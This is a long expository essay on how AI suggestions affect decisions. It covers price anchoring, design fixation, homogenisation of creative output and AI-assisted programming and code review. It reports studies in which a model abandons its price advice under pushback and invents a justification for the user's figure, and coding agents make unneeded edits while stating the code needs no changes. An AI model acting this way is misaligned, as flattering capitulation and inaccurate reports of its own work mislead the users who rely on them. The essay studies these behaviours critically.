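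About 1,200 participants had completed a survey on AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If the AI were right 95% of the time, rejecting correct figures would reduce accuracy far more.

### A price in the prompt

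The pull also works in reverse, from the user's message to the model's answer. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports on more than 350,000 requests to price a new T-shirt, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The instructions gave the shirt's cost of $12, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. With no price suggested, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

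In one version of the experiment, the user's request also included a price suggested by somebody else, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In another, the model first recommended a price. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?", and gave somebody else's suggested price and its source.

The table converts the average shifts in the first version into advice weights so that the models can be compared with people. The other columns show how often each model switched to exactly the suggested price after one challenge.

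| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, weight if mentioned at the start | GPT, weight if mentioned at the start | Claude, adopted after one challenge | GPT, adopted after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 84% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 100% | 26% |
| $78 / $70 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 98% | 32% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 64% | 1% |
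| $160 / $160 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 13% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

When the request mentioned the price at the start, both models gave substantial weight to plausible prices and very little to absurd ones, much as Yaniv's students discounted advice far from their own estimates. GPT usually changed its price more than Claude did. The source also affected both models' prices. Claude lowered its price by about $8 when McKinsey suggested $52 but by less than $3 when an intern did, and GPT's response to $47 depended even more on the source. But Claude favoured credible sources more consistently, while GPT raised its price by $11 or $12 whoever suggested $70.

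After a challenge, the order reversed. Claude usually gave up its recommendation completely, even for $30, while GPT often kept its own. With up to five challenges, Claude adopted the $160 price in 83% of conversations and GPT never did. Claude accepted $10, which was below cost, in only 13%.

Every challenge in Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment repeated a specific price and its source, so the experiment doesn't show what doubt alone would do, although they describe the challenge in their conclusions as "simply asking" whether the model is sure. In the older tests by Sharma and colleagues, doubt alone was often enough to change a factual answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the challenge was more forceful than the earlier mention, which began "Please also note".

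Claude's explanations changed along with its recommended prices. In one conversation it recommended $48 and called this a competitive price for a well-made basic shirt. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended exactly $160, placed the same shirt among luxury brands and warned that $48 might make it look ordinary. This resembles selective recall, since Claude used facts from the same product description to support a different number. A manager who read only the second answer could not tell that the number came from an intern.

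### The number comes back

A user's own figure can likewise come back looking like independent advice. Suppose the manager from the earlier example thinks that moving the shop's website will take 60 days. The model would estimate 90 if the prompt didn't include the manager's figure. The manager considers the two estimates equally reliable and plans to average them, which would give 75.

Suppose the manager instead says, "I think 60 days. Does that sound right?" The model moves halfway towards the manager's figure and answers 75. The manager averages 60 and 75 to get 67.5. They meant to give each estimate half the weight, but their own counted for three-quarters. That share is the earlier factor 1 − w + ws when the advice weight w and the model's leaning s are both 0.5.

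The model may be right to take the manager's estimate of 60 days into account, because the manager knows the website. The manager's mistake is to count the same evidence again when the model answers. If the model adopts the figure completely (s = 1), the manager's estimate doesn't change, but their confidence may rise. Repeating the figure doesn't justify a narrower margin of error, whereas two equally reliable and independent estimates that agree would justify one about 30% narrower than for a single estimate.

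The pricing experiment had no human participants, so it covers only the model's half of this loop. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that shows the whole loop better, using pictures instead of numbers. Sixty people had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a small robot with 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third used the AI image generator Midjourney (V4, the default version in May 2023).

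Designers use the term "fixation" for excessive attachment to an earlier idea. The researchers measured it by counting how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch. Their statistical model implies that about 24% of the features reappeared when people worked without help, 33% when they used image search and 35% when they used AI. The difference between the two tools was well within the margin of uncertainty. The AI group also produced somewhat fewer and less varied sketches than people working alone, but these differences were uncertain too.

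People reintroduced features of the example through their prompts. Of the 117 prompts they typed, 44% contained words from the written brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% contained "robot" or "chatbot". Midjourney produced human-like robots in 44% of its images. The more features of the example those images contained, the more appeared in the sketch that followed (a correlation of 0.56). Some of this correlation may reflect what people already had in mind when they wrote the prompt. Image search probably had a similar effect, because a search engine also returns what people ask for.

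People who moved away from the example could still become fixated. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face that resembled the generated images, and then drew two more like it. By the study's measure, these sketches showed little fixation because they shared few features with the example robot. Another participant started with unrelated prompts such as "dragon", then drew and abandoned a robot based on Einstein, and finished with an abstract design unlike the example.

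## Why different users end up with similar work

Fixation narrows one person's work, while homogenisation happens when different users receive similar suggestions and keep them in their final work. Sycophancy does little to prevent this in creative work, because someone who asks for a slogan or a story idea often has no initial preference for the model to follow.

### One model, many users

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, then drawing one at random and repeating. Two people who send the same request get separate draws from the same probabilities. If one answer has a 95% chance, both people will get it about 90% of the time.

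Probabilities as lopsided as this are common. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word examples of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, and most models answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When the models were asked just to "pick a word", they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. On 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. Answers varied most for virtues, where the top answer, honesty, took 23%. Oak was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer freely, so the one-word limit doesn't explain the pattern.

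People have favourite answers too. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with US students who, around 2004, had listed as many examples as they could think of. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
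|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The comparison is rough because the students wrote lists and the models gave single words. But the students were a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have varied more.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' answers. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named. If the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in English, the top answer would have taken 12% on average instead of 63%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that more than 94% of calls returned the same option even when prompts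 asked for each option to be equally likely.

A model's longer answers to the same request also tend to be similar. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues selected 100 of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. The researchers also found that models reused whole phrases when a request was reworded, though differences in how real users phrase their requests should still add some variety.

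### How training narrows the range

Preference training can make likely answers even likelier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which raters tend to prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. In the earlier formula, optimisation multiplies an answer's original probability p by e^(βr). Suppose that all answers are equally good and that their scores r differ only because raters like typical answers, so that r = a × log p, where a is the strength of the bias. Then

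new probability ∝ p × e^(βa log p) = p^(1 + aβ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to"; the results are then scaled to add up to one. In an invented example, a model asked for a metaphor about time chooses a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If aβ is 1, the river's share rises to 66%. If aβ is 3, it rises to 87% and the weaver's falls to 2%. Raters' mild preference for familiar answers can therefore remove most of the variety, even when they don't dislike the rarer ones.

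Reward models may add a bias of their own. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. The reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated about equally. The researchers argue that a reward model may then favour one of several equally good answers, and that training on its scores would teach the assistant to overuse that answer. Some weakening of the correlation was inevitable, though, because correlations shrink when the ratings hardly differ.

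Most of the narrowing probably begins before preference training. In an earlier stage called instruction tuning, developers usually train a base model, which can only continue text, on examples of requests and good answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four openly released models after each stage. Answers to the same request were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only modestly more similar.

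Parikh found a similar pattern in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer publishes a version from every stage of training. The base model matched the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after instruction tuning and 58% after preference training. Some of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether instruction tuning creates a model's favourite answers or brings out ones the base model already has. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that avoided the topics tested later. The model still showed clear favourites on most of those topics. Adding one example of a favourite metaphor raised that metaphor's share of answers to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no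 such effect, but adding five to seven copies did. Even without extra training, the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers when the prompt started with "Sure! Happy to help".

These results suggest that the favourites mostly come from the original text and that later training makes them dominant. Other evidence suggests that later training plays a larger role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared several versions of Olmo 3 and found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. This may explain part of the disagreement.

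A model can also learn a cliché in later training if the data repeats it often enough. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Models from different companies

Users who choose different assistants may still end up with similar work, because models from different companies can give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues compared 25 models and found that the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a model from Qwen, another Chinese family. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

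Pairs of models ranged from barely to clearly above the baseline similarity of about 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

A second measure also suggests partial overlap between models. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight of the 25 models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate, if the models did not differ in how they answered.

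The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from the original project by content and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, with many rarer comparisons besides. In their own sample from 15 mostly newer models, 81% used a river. The answers therefore concentrated heavily on one idea rather than forming two clusters. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

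Studies that gave people the same tasks provide better evidence. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett with 22 models and 102 people. On tests such as finding unusual uses for an object, a typical model was about as original as the average person or slightly more so, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, making the models' word choices more random increased variety but soon produced nonsense.

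Researchers have not established why the models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping data, or train their models on text that other models wrote, but they didn't test either explanation. Shared source text probably matters, because base models, which have had no later training, already share some favourite metaphors. When Fortier and colleagues prompted base models from three developers to answer in the style of an assistant, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But in a preliminary analysis, how often a metaphor appeared in the original training text was not enough to predict which one the models would use most.

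Later training can also make related models answer differently. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but Parikh found that V3.2 gave the third most unusual answers of all 105 models, while V3-0324's were far more conventional. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, and some recent Claude models became less so. But when Parikh compared only models of similar size, he found no clear trend across the six main developers.

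### From suggestions to finished work

Similar suggestions don't always lead to similar work, because people can edit, combine or reject them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an early test by Padmakumar and He in 2023, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were less varied than the others, which suggests that the kind of model mattered, not just whether people used one.

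In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people come up with ideas, using ChatGPT for half of the tasks and a creativity tool without AI for the rest. With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas and gave more detail, but different users' ideas were more alike. Each person's own ideas were no more alike than with the other tool, so a user looking only at their own list would have had no sign that ideas had become more similar across users.

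In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported a similar trade-off for short stories. Readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but those stories were significantly more similar to one another, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026).

Other well-known comparisons set human work against text the model wrote without a user's contribution. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each extra human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each extra GPT-4 essay, and that the gap widened as the collection grew. This shows what might happen if applicants had an assistant write the whole essay, but someone who writes with an assistant may keep much more of their own material.

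How much variety users' work keeps depends on what they ask the AI to do. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment comparing metaphors that people wrote alone, wrote from AI-generated ideas, or wrote themselves and had AI polish. The metaphors were least varied as a collection when AI supplied the ideas, but they stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and AI only improved the wording.

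### The average effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies, which gave 61 separate estimates of how much AI use affected the similarity of people's work. Each study compared people working with AI and people working without it. A shorter conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334. Work done with AI was therefore about a third of a standard deviation more similar, a small but statistically significant difference. The result held up in several checks, and publication bias did not explain it.

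To picture the size of the effect, suppose each piece of work is scored on how much it resembles the others, and the scores follow a bell curve. The average piece made with AI would score higher than about 63% of unassisted work, compared with 50% for the average unassisted piece. The two groups would still overlap heavily.

The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. One explanation is that a defined problem has fewer plausible solutions, and people rely more on the ones the AI suggests. Dolan reports no strong evidence of differences between open exercises, writing and visual art.

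De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at whether the effect lasts. In a few of the studies, participants did new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. They may have learnt a way of approaching problems from the assistant, or may still have had its earlier ideas in mind. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show whether the effect would last for months. Another small group of studies compared real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small loss of variety.

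The pooled figure averages many tasks and measures, so it doesn't predict how much variety a particular group will lose. The similarity measures could also distort some of the estimates. Many of the studies used embeddings, and Liu and Shu showed that embedding similarity scores depend partly on text length. Anderson and colleagues' participants wrote more detailed ideas with ChatGPT, so a comparison of those ideas needs to allow for length.

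### College essays before and after ChatGPT

Personal statements for American colleges are a demanding real-world test of homogenisation, because applicants try to stand out and write about their own lives. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares statements from 372,793 applicants before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, says that the applicants came from four universities.

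After the release, applicants used a more varied vocabulary, but the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays themselves. These changes were widespread and largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

This part of the research compares periods and doesn't observe who used AI. *Impersonal Statements*, an even earlier version with more than 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out trends already under way and effects of the pandemic. Such checks can't rule out every change after 2022. For example, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may have affected what applicants, particularly those from minorities, chose to write about. With so many essays, even tiny changes would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the loss of variety is large. But if only some applicants used ChatGPT,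 the average change would understate the change among those who did.

The researchers therefore also ran three controlled experiments, in which they could attribute differences to AI. AI use again made the words more varied and the ideas more alike, including among people who had been applicants in the larger comparison. This shows that AI can cause the pattern found in the real admissions essays, but how much of the change in those essays was due to AI remains uncertain. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a separate study of admissions essays, addresses this question by estimating AI use in each essay from its language.

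The experiments also suggest why readers might miss the loss. When people write without help, varied words tend to go with varied ideas, so a rich vocabulary is a reasonable sign of originality. In AI writing, this link was weaker or even reversed. Raters judged the later essays more creative, and the more varied vocabulary accounted for the increase. Raters gave these higher judgments even when they considered many essays together, which should have made the repeated ideas easier to notice.

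### Words, structure and ideas

A collection of texts can become more varied by one measure and less varied by another. "Time is a river that carries us to the sea" and "The years flow past like water" share very few words, so a program that counts different words would treat them as diverse, but a reader looking for new metaphors would find the same one in both.

Work on different subjects can still share a structure. Two applicants might write about a violin and a football team, but both open with a vivid scene, describe a setback and end with a lesson. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* notes a similar problem in fiction, citing research that found AI stories often repeated plot elements. Parikh cites another study in which six models shared one template for showing empathy.

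The right measure therefore depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared three kinds of automatic measure with human judgements of whether answers differed in ways that mattered. Measures based on vocabulary correlated with the human judgements at 0.67, those based on embeddings at 0.81, and AI judges given guidance about the task at 0.93. However, Schaeffer and colleagues warn that using language models to rate the similarity of language models' output is circular, partly because the models tend to prefer text that resembles what they would write.

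The similarity of ideas is usually the most relevant measure for users' decisions. A company choosing between ten marketing campaigns gains little if all ten describe the same plan in different words.

### Better for each person, narrower for the group

Giving every user the same suggestion can improve each person's work and still leave the group worse off. Suppose a charity asks ten people for a campaign idea and will use only the best. Working alone, each person proposes a different idea, and the ideas' quality scores average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will score about 8.1 on average.

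Suppose that AI raises the average score to 6, but the ten proposals are all versions of two ideas. The charity is effectively choosing between two ideas, and the better one will score about 7.1. Its best option is now a point worse than before, even though the average proposal is a point better. If the ten proposals contained five different ideas, the best would score about 8.3 and the charity would be better off. Homogenisation harms the charity here only when the loss of variety outweighs the improvement in quality.

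Individual participants have little reason to avoid producing similar work. The person who uses AI gets the credit for a better proposal, while the charity gets fewer ideas. People would have a reason to depart from the AI's suggestions if anyone rewarded unusual work enough, but the admissions study suggests that readers may reward varied wording instead.

The collective loss also depends on how many people use AI. If a share a of people use it, the average similarity across all pairs is

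H = a² × H₂ + 2a(1 − a) × H₁ + (1 − a)² × H₀

where H₂ is the average similarity between two AI users, H₁ between a user and a non-user, and H₀ between two non-users. Suppose H₂ is 0.6 and the others are 0.5. When 10% of people use AI, only 1% of pairs consist of two users, and the overall average is 0.501. At 50% it is 0.525, and at 90% it is 0.581. A loss that is almost invisible among early adopters can become noticeable when nearly everyone uses a similar assistant. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports this general pattern: AI assistance improved individual work and saved effort, but collective diversity declined as more people adopted the same assistant.

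De Rooij and Biskjaer similarly say that small effects may matter at scale. In this formula, though, universal use raises the average only to H₂, so a small effect on each user doesn't become an unlimited loss of variety. Variety could fall further if future models learn from text that earlier models helped to write. Parikh notes that in simulations of such training, rare answers disappear first.

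### When similarity is harmless or useful

A third of a standard deviation is a modest effect, and some of the variety that AI removes may not be worth keeping. Base models give more varied answers partly because they sometimes go off topic. Fortier and colleagues cite research by Shypula and others in which preference-trained models did better than base models when the comparison accounted for quality as well as variety. Some of the ideas people have without AI are also poor, so a fall in diversity could mean that fewer people proposed something unworkable.

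In many tasks, users should get the same answer, such as when they ask for the boiling point of water or the tax due on the same income. If an assistant helps more of them answer correctly, their answers become more similar, and a measure of homogenisation would count this as a loss. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* therefore argues that developers should preserve similarity in such tasks and increase variety only where it is useful. Programmers may benefit from choosing the same well-tested library, but rival firms may lose from following the same strategy, even if the advice is sound for each of them.

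In principle, AI can also increase variety. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) accepts that studies have found homogenisation in many fields but argues that the outcome depends on the skills and institutions around the technology. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a short review, cites work suggesting that language models can make groups more or less diverse depending on how people use them. A group whose members all think alike has little variety to lose, and a suggestion that many models make may still be new to a particular user.

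The country names in Parikh's comparison show how this could work. Two-thirds of the American students named the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others, with no country accounting for more than 31%. If the students had copied the models, their answers would have become more varied. But students in Tokyo and Paris would probably have started with different countries, and the same models would have given all three groups much the same list.

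## How suggestions change decisions made while programming

Programmers can test a suggestion by running it, unlike a writer given a story idea. If the code crashes, they know at once that something is wrong, while people asking for career or medical advice usually lack such prompt feedback. But running code tests only the situations that somebody thought to try.

### From writing code to judging it

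Suppose a developer moving the shop's website to its new payment system needs a form that accepts cards. Writing it by hand involves many small decisions, such as what the program should do if the bank doesn't reply. When a model writes the form, the code already contains those decisions, and the developer has to notice one before questioning it. If the code sends the payment again whenever the bank is slow, it may charge some customers twice, but a test with a single quick payment will still succeed.

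The developer can accept the code, edit it, reject it or ask again with more detail. The last decision is whether to merge it into the version the whole team shares. In many teams, colleagues first discuss each proposed change, called a pull request, and may ask for corrections. With a coding agent, which reads, edits and runs code over many steps, the developer may not look closely at anything until the whole change is finished. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a professional who let the AI coding tool Cursor do most of the work and felt "more like a product manager than a programmer".

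### Fourteen developers at work

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals each work for an hour on their own projects. The developers thought aloud and used whichever models they liked, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading code or running a program, 808 of which involved a model. They counted 228 prompts but only 14 cases in which a developer ignored a suggestion.

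They then looked for signs of cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure from sound reasoning. They worked with a cognitive psychologist to narrow a list of 239 known biases to 90 and sort these into 15 categories. The table shows the eight categories that appeared most often in model-related actions. An action could belong to several categories. It counted as undone if the developer later reversed, repeated or discarded it.

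| Category | Example | Actions | Later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification: choosing what works now despite later costs | A participant pasted in styling code from ChatGPT, unsure whether it would work, and it broke the page. | 156 | 46 (29%) |
| Suggester preference: trusting an automated source without evidence that it is better | A participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for a dashboard without reviewing it. When it failed, they did the same with another assistant. | 102 | 22 (22%) |
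| Familiarity preference: favouring known tools even when they work less well | A participant had ChatGPT convert some settings into Python, the language they knew better, which added nearly two minutes to a simple task. | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Memory bias: relying on what comes to mind most easily | A developer picks a suggested package because they used it recently. | 80 | 26 (33%) |
| Belief confirmation: judging answers by existing beliefs | After one faulty answer, a participant dismissed a later, correct one as more of the same. | 77 | 26 (34%) |
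| Fixation: keeping a first assumption despite new evidence | A participant blamed an error on the programming environment and kept duplicating the same code. The real cause was a wrong file path. | 76 | 33 (43%) |
| Optimism or pessimism: expecting too much or too little | A participant assumed ChatGPT would know their spacing preferences without being told. | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| Self-preference: overvaluing one's own work or judgement | A participant asked for help with a fault, then dismissed the answer and relied on a wrong assumption. | 31 | 12 (39%) |

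Of the bias categories, "suggester preference" resembles deference and "fixation" includes anchoring. The researchers coded 48.8% of all actions as involving at least one bias. The rate was 56.4% for actions that involved a model, which implies about 44% for the rest. Actions involving a model made up 46% of the biased actions, not 56.4% as the paper's abstract states.

Developers also undid model-related actions more often than other actions (29.5% against 22%). Among the types of bias, fixation had the highest rate of undone actions, although instant gratification led to more in total. But developers undid model-related actions at almost the same rate whether the researchers had coded them as biased (29.8%) or not (about 29%). Most of the actions coded as biased were therefore not wasted work, at least within the hour. A shortcut that causes trouble a month later would not count as undone,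 so the low rate for suggester preference could mean either that the suggestions worked or that nobody had yet noticed their faults.

The way the researchers labelled actions as biased is open to question. They settled disagreements through discussion, and they could see which actions involved a model. They also counted some harmless behaviour as bias, such as thanking the model, which they classed as treating it like a person. With only 14 participants, a few people can have a large effect on the results. The statistical tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent, but one developer working on a hard bug can produce a run of actions that all show fixation.

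Zhou and colleagues' study also had no group working without AI. Developers chose when to consult a model and may have done so on harder or less familiar work, where people make more mistakes anyway. The closest comparison is a 2020 study of developers who worked without language models. Zhou and colleagues applied its ten bias categories to their own recordings and classed 47.1% of actions as biased, compared with 45.7% in 2020. This gives no sign that models made biased decisions more common overall, though the two studies involved different people and tasks. Developers undid 25% of their actions in the new study and 53% in the old one. Models may have helped developers avoid false starts, or developers may have overlooked more of their mistakes.

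Participants who used a model only for easy work still showed bias. Seven of the 14 participants mostly gave the model demanding tasks, such as debugging or working through documentation, and they showed more optimism and memory bias. One of them asked for help setting up a website, received a long list of steps, completed the first and missed the second. The other seven kept the demanding work for themselves and showed more self-preference and fixation. With seven people in each group, this difference is only suggestive.

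The researchers also described 15 biased scenarios to another 22 developers and asked how often each happens and what effect it has. For eight of the categories, more than half answered "often" or "always". At least half saw a negative effect in every category except treating the model like a person. These answers suggest that the scenarios are familiar to developers, but they are opinions about programmers in general, so they can't confirm the rates from the recordings.

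### Agents that keep editing

Someone who can't tell when code is good enough may keep asking an agent to improve it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such requests. They used 60 Java programs that needed little work: 50 short reference solutions to standard problems and ten highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the code (improve its structure without changing what it does), never saying what to change or why. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running three GPT models, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running two Claude models.

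The agents edited the code in 85% of the 3,000 turns. Some of the first edits were justified, because standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn. Later turns brought little further improvement, but the agents still made changes at least 83% of the time.

When an agent declined to change the code, it usually said so openly, in one case replying, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." But agents often made more changes when asked again. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model, but its later changes added up to 6.7 times the program's original length.

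Before they first stopped, the agents had added, deleted or altered 8 to 31 times as many lines as the short programs originally contained, depending on the model. For the student projects, they had changed 0.5 to 0.9 times the original number of lines. The figures for the short programs are higher partly because those programs were so small. The shortest had 13 lines, so a few extra methods (named blocks of code that do one job) could double its length.

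Agents also undid their own work. In the average short program, GPT-5.4 removed 13 classes or methods that it had added in an earlier turn, while GPT-5.5 removed 1.5. Agents restored something they had deleted much less often. GPT-5.4-mini did this most, about 1.3 times per program, and the Claude models almost never did. The programs still grew, because every model added far more than it removed.

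The paper also reports that agents often edited code while stating that it needed no changes. For Opus 4.8 on the student projects, this happened in 72% of the turns containing such a statement. This result is less reliable because the researchers found the statements with a keyword search they had tuned to find turns without edits. If the search wrongly flagged a turn with an edit, the agent would appear to contradict itself. For example, the search might flag a turn in which an agent tidied one last method and then reported that the code was in good shape.

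Jiang and colleagues treat this behaviour as sycophancy. Although that is debatable because the user asked for the edits, a request to keep refactoring implies that the code still needs work, and an agent that makes unnecessary edits endorses that belief. The agent could instead ask what the user wants to achieve, as agents did in 275 of the 454 turns in which they left the code unchanged.

The researchers deliberately simulated a worst case, because few users would ask ten times without giving a reason. They therefore also tried requests modelled on those of experienced developers, and the agents changed even more code before stopping. However, those requests gave specific directions, so the user may have wanted some of the extra changes. Agents also kept editing in large open-source projects. The changes there were smaller relative to the size of the code, but could still run to thousands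 of lines in a single turn. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after the changes.

An unneeded edit usually does more harm than a flattering sentence. Flattery is harmful only if it changes what the user believes or does, but an unneeded edit takes up people's time even if it persuades nobody. Suppose an agent spends one minute making a pointless change of 100 lines. If a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing it, and six developers later spend five minutes each reading it, the change has taken up 40 minutes of their time. Every edit may also introduce a fault, and reviewers find fewer problems in larger changes. A developer can easily discard the edit before it is merged. After that, other code may depend on it, and colleagues who never saw the conversation may assume somebody had a reason for it.

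### Comments from AI reviewers

AI tools also review pull requests, and developers often seem to resist their suggestions. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the 31,073 comments they replied to, accepted 36.4% and raised the rest with colleagues. The researchers sorted 297 replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the others, after checking that it mostly agreed with their own labels.

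But CodeRabbit had made 332,693 comments in these projects, and more than 90% received no reply. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just fix the code. The rejection rate among all comments could therefore be much lower than 56%.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, instead counted how often people marked AI comments as resolved. Across 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects, people marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. This measure probably overstates acceptance, because people can also mark a comment as resolved after deciding to ignore it. The two studies covered different tools and projects, so neither gives a general acceptance rate for AI review.

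Their evidence on why developers say no is more informative. Lin and colleagues sorted the rejections by reason:

| Reason for rejecting a CodeRabbit comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
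| Somebody had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a web page might keep loading new content forever, and the developer explained that the server prevented this. In another, it recommended adding error handling, and the developer replied that the prototype intentionally had none.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had in fact accepted the suggestion. In the rest, developers most often said that the design was intentional (112 discussions), followed by saying that the suggestion was incorrect (67). The most active fifth of contributors to each project defended an intentional design in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other contributors. Other contributors more often said that the suggestion was wrong (19% against 11%). Knowing a project well seems to help people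 recognise when a generally sensible suggestion doesn't suit it.

In these studies the AI did the reviewing, so the rejected comments don't show that reviewing makes people more critical than writing does. The people who turned down its comments had often written the code themselves. By the time a comment arrived, they had settled on a design and knew their reasons for it, so they had a strong initial leaning. A developer who asks a model for new code may have no alternative in mind to compare it with.

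Developers may also resist criticism from an AI because acting on it usually creates work, whereas accepting new code saves it. Consistent with this, people acted on 75.5% of AI comments that included a fix they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of those that didn't. However, the AI may have offered ready-made fixes mainly for simple problems. Neither study compared the same developers writing code and responding to reviews, so both explanations remain untested.

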